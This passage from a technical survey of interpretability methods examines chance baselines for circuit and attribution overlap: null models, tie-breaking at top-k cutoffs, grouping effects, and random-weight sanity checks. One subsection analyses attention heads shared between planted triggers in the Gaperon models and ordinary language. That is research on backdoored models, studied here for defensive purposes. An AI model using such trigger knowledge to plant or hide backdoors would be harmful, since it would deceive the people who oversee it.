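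The right baseline is less clear for edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) builds circuits backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. It then removes any component left without an input or an output. Any edge could end up in such a circuit, so all 32,491 belong in the pool. But many combinations of edges are impossible, and a uniform draw can still produce them.

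A better null model would give the edges random scores and then run the same search and pruning. Small random circuits built this way would tend to include edges near the output, because the search starts there, so they would overlap more than circuits drawn uniformly at random. The null model should also use the circuit sizes after pruning. In one of the tests by Hanna and colleagues, pruning reduced a circuit of 1,000 edges to 807 and removed every edge from circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

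Edges that scored close to zero should stay in the pool, because the method is meant to filter them out, and removing them afterwards would make the pool depend on the results. For small edge circuits, the choice of pool rarely changes the conclusion. If an analyst could rule out nine tenths of the edges in advance, the expected Jaccard index for two circuits of 200 edges would rise from 0.003 to 0.032, which is still low. The choice matters more for heads, where halving the pool raises the chance level for two circuits of 26 heads from 0.10 to 0.22.

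### Component reuse across tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether circuits are specific to one task. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, they compared the circuit for the indirect-object task with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the colour of one object from a short list.

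The indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 heads. Four other heads were only in the indirect-object circuit and three were only in the Colored Objects circuit, so the overlap was 25/32, or 78%. This is a Jaccard index, which can easily be mistaken for the share of one circuit's heads that appear in the other. That share is higher, at 25/29 (86%) for the indirect-object circuit and 25/28 (89%) for the Colored Objects circuit.

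Merullo and colleagues didn't give a chance level. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads from a pool of 384 would share 2.1 heads on average, with an expected Jaccard index of 0.039. If only half of the heads were realistic candidates, the expected index would be 0.08. The observed overlap is therefore about 10 to 20 times chance.

Circuits for other tasks are a more demanding comparison. Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for completing a date range with a later year (Greater Than) and for naming a country's capital. They reported that these overlap with the first two circuits by 17% to 25%, as evidence that high overlap isn't automatic. However, nine of the 18 components in the Greater Than circuit and nine of the 16 in the capitals circuit are MLP blocks, the layers that process each position separately. These could not have been shared, because the search for the first two circuits covered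 only attention heads.

| Circuit | Compared with | Share of all components | Share of heads | Chance for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Than | Indirect object | 3/18 = 17% | 3/9 = 33% | 8% |
| Greater Than | Colored Objects | 4/18 = 22% | 4/9 = 44% | 7% |
| Capitals | Heads in both | 4/16 = 25% | 4/7 = 57% | 7% |
| Colored Objects | Indirect object | not applicable | 25/28 = 89% | 8% |

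With the MLP blocks removed, the control tasks also overlap well above chance. The original pair still overlaps more, at 89% against 33% to 57% for the controls, but the contrast is much smaller than before, when it was 78% against 17% to 25%. Some of the shared heads probably do general work, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

The result also varied with model size. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each of the two main tasks and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, so the probability that two random lists of ten would share five or more is about four in 100 million. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, two random lists would share none 92% of the time. Many of the top heads in XL still did similar jobs in both tasks, which counting shared heads can't show. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects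 in Transformers* cites this work as evidence that reuse can occur, and cautions against assuming that it will or won't occur in a new setting.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether such sharing is specific to related tasks. They compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five language models. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits that two methods found for the same task. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

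Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads. If two circuits each contained 22 random MLP blocks and one random head, their expected Jaccard index would be 0.68, compared with 0.05 for two sets of 23 drawn at random from all 234 components. A bias toward one type of component can therefore produce high overlap even if the tasks share no specific mechanism.

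Li and Subramani also switched off each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy. Switching off another task's EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. They conclude that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm.

At the level of single neurons, the circuits for most pairs of tasks hardly overlapped, but the chance level was also much lower. Few neurons recurred across examples, so each task's circuit contained less than 1% of the pool, and the Jaccard index expected by chance was below 0.005. An overlap that looks like zero on a heatmap could still be several times the chance level.

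### Heads shared by language triggers

Lasnier and colleagues found that three to six of the top ten heads for Gaperon's planted triggers were also among the top ten for ordinary language, far more than their hypergeometric null predicts. According to the models' technical report, *Gaperon* (2025), the three model sizes have 512, 1,024 and 1,280 heads.

The null treats every head as equally likely, but the study's heatmaps show that heads with strong effects cluster in the upper layers. In the middle-sized model, the trigger heads were mostly in the upper third of the layers. If both lists could come only from the top 11 of its 32 layers, the pool would be 352 heads, and the chance of two random lists sharing five or more would be about one in 700,000. The overlaps in that model, five heads for French and six for German, are therefore still far above chance.

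Weaker overlaps are more sensitive to the pool of eligible heads. In the smallest model, three shared heads would have a probability of 0.0006 if all 512 heads were eligible, but 0.017 if only the 160 heads in the top five layers were. Neither probability is corrected for testing several models and languages.

An unrelated control task, like the one Pandey used, would show how many of the shared heads matter for almost any prompt. Lasnier and colleagues compared French and German with Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers, and many of the same heads were active. This suggests that the heads handle output language in general, but doesn't rule out a broader role, because all four comparisons involve language switching.

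Other evidence from Lasnier and colleagues partly fills the gap. For each model, they took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average output after a trigger with its output in ordinary text. The cosine similarity was 0.37 to 0.80 within the same language, except for French in the smallest model (0.13), and closer to zero between languages. Switching off the shared heads impaired German in all three models but had little effect on French in the two larger ones. They suggest that extensive French training data gave the larger models alternative routes for French.

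### How size limits the overlap

Circuits can share most of their components but few edges, because they can connect the same components differently. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, the Jaccard index was at least 0.25 for components but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

Component overlap needs its own chance level, and random sets of edges give a poor one because real circuits concentrate their edges on fewer components. In the graph with 32,491 edges, each head has between 412 and 434 edges, so a random set of 200 edges touches about 143 of the 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two such sets have an expected Jaccard index of 0.003 for edges but about 0.85 for components. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested component overlap against random sets with the same number of components as the real circuits. If two circuits each touched 60 of the 156 components,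 for example, the expected index would be 0.24.

Unequal sizes also cap the Jaccard index at the ratio of the smaller size to the larger, which can be very low for circuits. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an index of 0.001. The share of the smaller circuit contained in the larger one is 100%, but a random circuit of 10,000 edges would contain 31% of the smaller one on average.

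### 7,561 circuits for one behaviour

These effects matter especially for reading Mahale's study, which asked whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The question is whether two competent analysts who examined the same model with the same tool would file the same explanation.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and varied seven choices: how to score edges, how to switch them off, how to alter the prompts, how to measure performance, where to set the threshold, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 combinations, and the other 7,561 each yielded a circuit and a claim.

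Across all pairs of these circuits, the mean Jaccard index was 0.14, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. The median circuit had 200 edges. At that size the chance level is 0.003, so Mahale describes the observed mean as about 45 times chance.

Beating chance is easy in such a large pool. Two random circuits of 200 edges share 1.2 edges on average, and the probability that they share six or more is only about 0.002. Two methods that agreed on six of their 200 edges would therefore beat chance convincingly while disagreeing on 97% of the circuit. Mahale likewise warns that "beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much". Random edges are also easy to beat in tests of performance. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ranked above 100 random edge sets of the same size.

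The ratio of 45 is also a mismatch, because it divides a mean over pairs of circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges by the chance level for two circuits of 200 edges. Mahale lists how many circuits had each size, so we can calculate a chance level for the actual mixture of pairs. This level is higher, about 0.023, because pairs of very large circuits overlap substantially by chance. The observed mean is therefore about six times chance.

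The same circuit sizes also limit how high the Jaccard index can be. In 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times larger than the other, so their index couldn't exceed 0.04 even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger. A median of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are nearly disjoint. Averaged over all pairs, the highest possible index is about 0.29. The observed 0.14 is about 44% of the way from the chance value of 0.023 to this maximum, since (0.14 − 0.023)/(0.29 − 0.023) = 0.44.

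Comparing only circuits of the same size avoids the problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) did this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, where they reran circuit discovery on four samples of prompts and reported the average Jaccard index separately for each target number of edges.

### Why the pooled comparison reversed

Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a claim about where the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed". The program produced nine different claims. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations of settings lead to different claims.

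When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones, which suggests that circuit discovery gives more consistent claims than random selection. Without that restriction, the flip rate was 0.73 for discovered circuits and 0.68 for random circuits of the same sizes, which suggests the opposite.

| Edges | Circuits | Share of same-size pairs | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
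|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 53% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 2% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.5% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.5% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 1% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 1% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 36% | 0 | 0 |

The large random circuits explain this. A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 components in more than 98% of draws, and larger sets almost always do. Because the claim depends on which components a circuit touches, nearly every random circuit of these sizes leads to the same claim. These sizes make up 45% of the circuits, so about 20% of all random pairs agree automatically. Discovered circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 edges are more concentrated and still lead to three different claims.

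The two circuits are the same size in 21% of all pairs. Among the other 79%, the published rates imply that claims flip in about 85% of discovered pairs and 74% of random pairs. These pairs of unequal size largely determine the pooled figures and produce the reversal.

Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, but the result mostly describes very small circuits, because circuits of ten edges make up 53% of the same-size pairs and contribute most of the flips. Discovered circuits gave more consistent claims than random ones at every size up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, but only because they touched nearly everything and so gave nearly the same answer each time, which lowers the flip rate without providing information about the model.

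Size also helps explain why the two most common claims contradict each other. One places the behaviour in early layers (41% of circuits) and the other in late layers (28%). All 2,067 circuits of 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and the counts imply that it was the one about early layers. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions largely because one kept many more edges. But when Mahale removed all mention of size from the claims and held size fixed, the layers still flipped in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

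### Agreement on individual examples

Different circuits might still compute the same function, so Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, because unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would also have agreed on nearly 60%.

Kappa was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, so pooling doesn't explain this result. Raw agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.92 as accuracy rose from 51% to 95%, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of examples.

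Kappa is low for different reasons at the two ends of this range. The least accurate circuits had an accuracy of 51%, barely better than guessing between two names, so they had little function to share. The most accurate circuits performed the task but made their few mistakes on different examples. Mahale is right that the circuits aren't interchangeable, though for the smallest ones this may only show that ten edges are too few to perform the task.

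In another pooled result, claims flipped in 73% of pairs, while circuits disagreed on only 40% of examples. This suggests that the explanations differ more than the behaviour, but the result was less robust because the gap fell short of Mahale's preset minimum of 0.10 at six of the ten sizes.

The remaining settings are also unbalanced. One performance measure lost 13 of its 3,960 combinations and another lost 3,083, so a single measure accounts for 52% of the circuits. The confidence intervals apply only to this grid of settings. All the results come from one model and one task. When Mahale published them in August 2026, a planned replication on Pythia-160m, a language model with a different architecture, had not begun.

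## Handling ties, grouping and shortlists in circuit comparisons

Many studies avoid the problem of unequal circuit sizes by comparing only the ten highest-scoring units from each circuit. This can cause other problems when scores tie at the cutoff, when each unit is a group of smaller ones, or when there are barely more than ten candidates. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, encountered all three problems and measured the effect of each.

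### Circuits for predicting proof steps

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next proof command from a short list of known facts and a goal. Four of their nine tasks need a single rule, such as combining proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q", and the other five combine rules. A program generates every example from fixed rules with random names and irrelevant premises, so differences between circuits are less likely to come from quirks of the data.

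The main models have eight layers of 128 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Some are dense, with no restriction on their weights, and others are weight-sparse, meaning that training holds a set share of the weights at zero. Sheng and Fu took this method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) because sparse models tend to have smaller circuits that are easier to inspect.

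The main comparison is between a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights are zero. Sheng and Fu matched the two models' circuits by task, circuit type and prompt, which gave 16 pairs for prompts that both models solved and 16 for near misses. The figures below are for the solved prompts unless stated otherwise.

### Ties at the cutoff

Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's edges belonged to each, and kept the top ten. The lists for the dense and sparse models had a mean Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would have an index of about 0.005, so the two models seem to rely on nearly the same heads.

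However, many heads have the same count, and the software breaks ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, keeping the same circuits and scores, the index fell to 0.028, or about one shared head for every two pairs of lists.

For example, suppose two models each have 100 heads. Every head has three edges, except head 57 in model 1 and head 83 in model 2, which each have four.

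| Tie-breaking rule | Model 1's top ten | Model 2's top ten | Shared heads | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest head number first | 57 and 1 to 9 | 83 and 1 to 9 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Random | 57 and nine random others | 83 and nine random others | 0.99 on average | 0.055 on average |

Only one head stands out in each model, and it is not the same one. The overlap of nine heads comes entirely from the numbering.

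The expected number of shared heads can be calculated without simulation. Corsi and Urbano show that if a group of tied items occupies ranks t to b, each item makes the top d with probability (d − t + 1)/(b − t + 1). In the example, the tied heads occupy ranks 2 to 100, so each makes the top ten with probability 9/99. Multiplying each head's probabilities in the two lists and summing the products gives an expected 0.99 shared heads. The average Jaccard index still requires simulation.

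Ties also appeared in 72% of the search-engine rankings that Corsi and Urbano examined. They are especially likely when the score is a count, as it is here, or when many units score zero.

An ordinary significance test doesn't reveal the problem. Sheng and Fu also compared the index of 0.666 with random draws from the 31 heads that appeared on at least one list, which averaged 0.199 (p < 0.001). Rejecting random selection was correct, since choosing the lowest numbers isn't random. A better null model would shuffle one model's scores across its heads and apply the same tie-breaking rule. In the example, this would usually produce nine shared heads again, so the excess over chance would be close to zero.

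Repeating the comparison doesn't reveal the problem either. With ties broken by head number, models from different training runs at the same sparsity had an average index between 0.56 and 0.95. These values should raise suspicion, even though they look like a successful replication. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so separately trained models have no particular reason to give the same job to the same head number.

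The randomised figure of 0.028 is still about five times the uniform level. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the same set of about 190 heads would overlap about as much, and a single layer has 128 heads. A shared preference for a few layers could therefore explain the remaining overlap, and a layer-matched null would test this.

### Grouping edges by head

Hanna and colleagues showed that circuits tend to overlap more in their components than in their edges. To measure how much overlap comes from grouping alone, Sheng and Fu gave each candidate head as many artificial edges as it had real ones, with a minimum of one. For each model, they randomly selected up to ten of these edges and grouped them by head. The Jaccard index between the resulting lists averaged 0.250 for solved prompts and 0.225 for near misses. Heads with many edges tend to appear on both models' lists, even when the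 draws are independent.

This null model is useful for testing claims that heads are more stable than individual connections. Here 0.666 is well above 0.250, so grouping alone can't explain it. Tie-breaking can explain it, but a reader who saw only the grouping null would not know that.

The grouping level of 0.250 is also much higher than the 0.028 from random tie-breaking. Random lists of ten heads would reach 0.250 only if they came from a pool of about 25, so most of the edges in this null probably came from a short list of heads. This null is a baseline for the original score, not for the randomised one.

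### Two null models for connection groups

Sheng and Fu also compared connections after sorting them into groups. Two connections belong to the same group if they are in the same layer, link the same types of component, and have the same relationship to the circuits for single-rule tasks. That relationship depends, for example, on whether a component also appears in a single-rule circuit or only in the circuit for the combined task. The top-ten groups had a mean Jaccard index of 0.163, and Sheng and Fu compared this value with two null models.

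| Prompts | Observed | Uniform null | p | Score-weighted null | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by both models | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.319 |
| Near misses | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.387 |

Rejecting the uniform null would support the claim that the two models favour some of the same groups, but the evidence is weak, with p = 0.040 for one set of prompts and 0.100 for the other. The 16 pairs also come from the same two models and a handful of tasks, so they aren't independent, and the true p-values are probably higher.

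The score-weighted null, which takes its weights from each model's own scores, tests whether the lists match more closely than expected from two models that each tend to pick their own high-scoring groups. The observed overlap does not pass this test, so it does not support the claim that the models share particular connections beyond a common tendency to favour certain large groups.

That result doesn't show that the models have nothing in common, because weights taken from the scores being compared can make real agreement look like chance. It is therefore better to report both chance levels than to choose one. The chance-corrected Jaccard index is 0.04 under the uniform null and 0.01 under the score-weighted null, so the agreement is slight either way.

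Sheng and Fu chose the 75% model in advance, but it is unusual. The other sparse models overlapped with the dense one more than the score-weighted null predicts.

| Sparse model | Observed Jaccard | Score-weighted null | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of weights at zero | 0.287 | 0.215 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.07 |

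The 75% and 90% models have almost the same raw overlap with the dense model, but only the 90% model's overlap is clearly above its chance level. Each row compares one pair of models, so the differences between rows may not hold for other training runs.

The uniform level also depends on the pool and on the length of the lists. The pool contains only the 37 groups that appeared on at least one list, and adding groups that no list selected would lower the chance level. Two full lists of ten from this pool would have an expected index of 0.162, almost exactly the observed value, so a reader who took "top ten" literally would conclude that there was no excess over chance. The published level of 0.126 is lower because the null model keeps the actual list lengths, and many of the lists must have had fewer than ten groups.

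### Candidate lists barely longer than ten

Sheng and Fu also ran circuit extraction twice on the same model, changing only the random seed. The top-ten connection groups had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, this is only slightly above chance, since random draws from the candidate groups gave 0.75 to 0.77.

The chance level is this high because there were few candidates. If both runs select ten at random from the same n candidates, they are expected to share 100/n of them.

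| Candidates | Fewest groups the lists can share | Expected Jaccard | Probability of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.015 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.000005 |

Identical lists of 11 or 12 candidates would therefore produce roughly the chance level found for the sparse model. The dense model's chance level was about 0.6, which corresponds to 13 or 14 candidates. The real candidate lists may have differed in content or length, so these numbers are only a guide.

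The dense and sparse models have nearly the same raw repeatability, but the dense model's is 0.17 to 0.18 above its chance level and the sparse model's is only 0.03 to 0.04 above its own. On one set of prompts, six of 18 comparisons were individually significant at the 5% level for the dense model and none for the sparse model. On the other set, eight of 18 were significant for the dense model and one for the sparse model.

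The lack of significant results for the sparse model is weak evidence that its circuits vary between runs, because each top-ten list leaves out only one or two candidates. With 11 candidates, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.09, so the test can never reach significance at the 5% level. With 12, only a perfect match can, because the probability of sharing nine or more groups by chance is 0.32.

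The order of the candidates is more informative than the top-ten sets, which were too coarse to show that repeated extraction gives a similar ranking. Rank-biased overlap between the two runs was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 when Sheng and Fu shuffled the rankings. This chance level is lower than the earlier formula gives because they rescaled the measure to the depth that both lists reach. After correction for chance, rank-biased overlap is 0.76 to 0.80 for both models, whereas the corrected Jaccard index for the sparse model is about 0.13.

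A comparison of shallower models has the same problem. Before reinforcement learning, the dense and 75%-sparse models had an index for connection groups of 0.14 to 0.15 with eight layers and about 0.40 with four. The chance levels were 0.14 to 0.17 for eight layers and 0.38 to 0.39 for four, so the higher index is not evidence that shallow models share more of their structure. Chance agreement is higher in the four-layer models because connection groups are defined by layer, and fewer layers mean fewer possible groups. None of the individual comparisons at either depth was significant.

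### An analysis without ties

As a separate check, Sheng and Fu scored individual weights instead of counting edges. They adapted EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the previous section, and summed the absolute scores of each head's weights to get the head's score. These scores are continuous, and no list had a tie at the cutoff. The models came from a different training run than those in the main comparison.

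The mean Jaccard index for the top ten heads was 0.00585, against 0.00534 for random heads (p = 0.60). An average of 0.00585 over nine tasks means the dense and sparse models shared exactly one head, in one task. Random lists would share 0.88 heads in total.

Sheng and Fu changed the output of each head in turn and measured how much the model's loss changed. Ranking the heads by this change gave the same figure.

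The models' top ten individual weights didn't overlap in any task, but this can't show that they overlap less than chance. The pool contains about 400 million weights, so the overlap expected by chance was also zero to the precision of the simulation.

The weight scores seem to measure something real. In 16 of 18 cases, zeroing the 10,000 highest-ranked weights increased the loss more than zeroing random weights from the same matrices. Noisy scores alone are therefore unlikely to explain the low overlap.

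The two models could still work the same way, because head numbers are arbitrary and different heads could carry out the same steps. In one example from Sheng and Fu, both models read information early, select from it in the middle layers and write the result late, but with different components.

### Graph sizes and added components

Sheng and Fu's other results concern circuit size. They applied reinforcement learning to models previously trained on single-rule tasks only, on combined tasks only, or on a curriculum that started with single rules and added combinations. They then ranked the three conditions by the share of the network in the circuit.

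For two types of circuit, they checked whether the ranking of the three conditions by circuit size changed when they represented each head's query and key inputs as separate nodes instead of one. For the third type, they repeated the extraction. The ranking stayed the same for all three types in both sets of training data. Two random rankings of three conditions match one time in six, so a single match would be weak evidence, but six matches are fairly convincing even though they aren't independent. However, for the circuits that they pruned to a set loss budget, the ranking depended on the budget. The curriculum condition had the largest circuits at the strictest budget and the second largest at the others.

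They also measured the bridge fraction, the share of a combined-task circuit that lies outside the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks. It was highest in the curriculum condition, which also had the largest accuracy gains on combined tasks (25 and 31 percentage points). But bridge fractions also have a chance level. If two single-rule circuits each cover a random share f of the network, the expected bridge fraction is (1 − f)², the share of the network that neither covers. The values in the table are based on the assumption that single-rule circuits are as large as combined-task ones.

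| Training data | Earlier training | Share of network in circuit | Bridge fraction by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately varied | Curriculum | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Moderately varied | Single rules | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Moderately varied | Combinations | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Extensively varied | Curriculum | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Extensively varied | Single rules | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
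| Extensively varied | Combinations | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The curriculum condition would have the highest bridge fractions based on circuit size alone, because its circuits are smaller and leave more of the network uncovered. The observed values are about one and a half times the chance level, so some of the contrast probably remains after accounting for size. Sheng and Fu treat the link between bridge fraction and accuracy as an association. They have more direct evidence from one sparse model, where switching off the added components lowered accuracy on all five combined tasks (in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%) but barely affected the single-rule tasks.

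### Checks for a published overlap

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state which graph they report, the extraction rule and pruning threshold, how they represent queries and keys, the level at which they compare circuits, and any control tests. For a top-k overlap, a reader with access to the scores can also make these checks:

1. Count the units that have the same score as the last one on the list, and the places they fill. Suppose six heads are clearly in the top ten and the other four places go to members of a group of 50 tied heads. If the same 50 are tied in both models, breaking ties by number makes all four places match. Random tie-breaking would produce only 4 × 4/50 = 0.32 matches on average.
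2. Break the ties at random many times, independently for each list, and report the average overlap and its range. If it falls sharply, the original figure mostly reflects the order in which the software stored the units.
3. If the study merged small units into larger ones, draw the small units at random and merge them in the same way to get the chance level.
4. Find the length of the candidate list and the actual length of each top-k list, then calculate the expected overlap. If the candidate list is only slightly longer than k, compare the rankings or use a smaller k.

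A reader without the scores can still check whether they were counts or included many zeros, since both make ties likely. The number of candidates is often easier to find, and it is enough to judge an index of 0.80 against chance. That index would be far above chance with 100 candidates but slightly below it with 11.

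## Checking whether agreement above chance reflects the model

Agreement above a suitable null has some common cause, but the cause need not be anything the model learned. In the study by Sheng and Fu, for example, the high overlap between top heads came mostly from how the software broke ties. Two methods can also agree because their formulas overlap or because both respond to the same property of the input. To check for these causes, an analyst can compare the formulas, repeat the comparison on a model with random weights, test what the selected units do, and try the methods on models with a known mechanism.

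### Methods that share a formula

Gradient times input gives feature i the score xᵢgᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's value and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to it. Integrated Gradients multiplies the feature's difference from a baseline by the average gradient along the path from that baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero, both scores contain the factor xᵢ, which doesn't depend on the model.

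That factor can produce agreement by itself. In this example, the two methods' gradients have a rank correlation of exactly zero, but their scores have a rank correlation of 0.70.

| Feature | Input | Gradient 1 | Gradient 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2 | 5 | 48 | 120 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

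The size of the effect depends on how unequal the inputs are. Taking logarithms doesn't change a ranking by absolute score, and it turns the product into a sum, log|xᵢ| + log|gᵢ|. Suppose log|xᵢ| has variance V across features, while the logs of the two methods' gradients each have variance W and are independent of each other and of the input. The two sums have a covariance of V, and each has variance V + W, so their correlation is

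r = V/(V + W).

If V = W, then r = 0.50, and Spearman's rho is 0.48 when the logs are normally distributed. If the log inputs have twice the standard deviation of the log gradients, r is 0.80 and rho is 0.79. If the scores are ranked with their signs and the gradients' signs are random, the correlation averages zero.

The mismatched-input null doesn't correct for this because it pairs scores from inputs with different values of xᵢ. The paired scores no longer share that factor, so agreement caused by the factor looks like real agreement about individual inputs. A better null would shuffle one method's gradients among the features and then multiply them by the original input.

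Some methods are even equivalent on certain networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one version of DeepLIFT, with a baseline of zero, is equivalent to gradient times input in networks that have no biases and use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Integrated Gradients with the same baseline also gives the same scores, because scaling the input up or down doesn't change the gradient of these networks. Most real networks have biases, so the match is only approximate, but it may still help explain why gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients in the disagreement study by Krishna and colleagues.

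Circuit methods can share a formula as well. Activation patching replaces an edge's activation z with its value z′ on an altered prompt and measures how much the output changes, which takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the change in the loss L as

(z′ − z) · ∇L.

Hanna and colleagues call edge attribution patching (EAP) "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline. Their own method, EAP-IG, keeps the factor z′ − z, the difference in activation between the original and altered prompts, and averages the gradient over five steps between the two. Because both methods use this factor, overlap between their circuits is weak evidence for either. Comparing them with activation patching is a good test of how well they approximate it, but it can't show whether the altered prompts were well chosen. An edge with the same activation on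 both prompts scores zero under all three methods, even if the task depends on it.

Comparing methods from different families is more informative. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) divides attribution methods roughly into those that use backpropagation, such as Integrated Gradients, and those that alter the input, such as LIME. But methods from different families can share a baseline, such as a black image, and then both give black pixels a score of zero.

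On a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP all return each feature's weight times its value. The value belongs in the attribution because a feature's contribution to such a model depends on it. But the three methods would agree just as well if the weights were random.

### Random weights as a baseline

An analyst can measure this kind of agreement directly by giving the model random weights, running both methods on the same inputs, and using their average agreement as the chance level. Suppose two methods have a feature agreement of 0.60 on the trained model and 0.45 on randomised copies, and the chance level under the uniform size-matched null is 0.10. The corrected score is 0.56 with that null but only 0.27 with the random-weight baseline. Averaging over several sets of random weights is best, because a single set may be unusual.

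Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that uses random weights to check one method at a time. They compared each method's map for a trained image classifier with its map for the same network after randomising the weights, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, did not change, no matter how many layers had random weights.

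For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After several rounds of randomisation, the maps still looked like the originals, and their absolute scores remained rank-correlated. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The common factor predicts this pattern, because the inputs keep their sizes while the signs of the gradients become random.

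Later studies repeated the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, since a method that computed arbitrary numbers from the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it interprets low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

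Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result also depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so both a trained network and a random one might respond to it. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks, and wouldn't show that the method ignores the model.

They therefore designed tasks on which trained and random networks should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they combined two photographs into one image, and only one photograph determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random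 ones. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

The same objection applies to agreement between methods. If there is only one object to find, two methods may correctly agree on it in the trained network and also agree on it in a network with random weights. Correcting for the agreement in the random network would then remove real agreement. The random-weight baseline is more informative for images with several objects or texts with many irrelevant words.

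### Trained and untrained text classifiers

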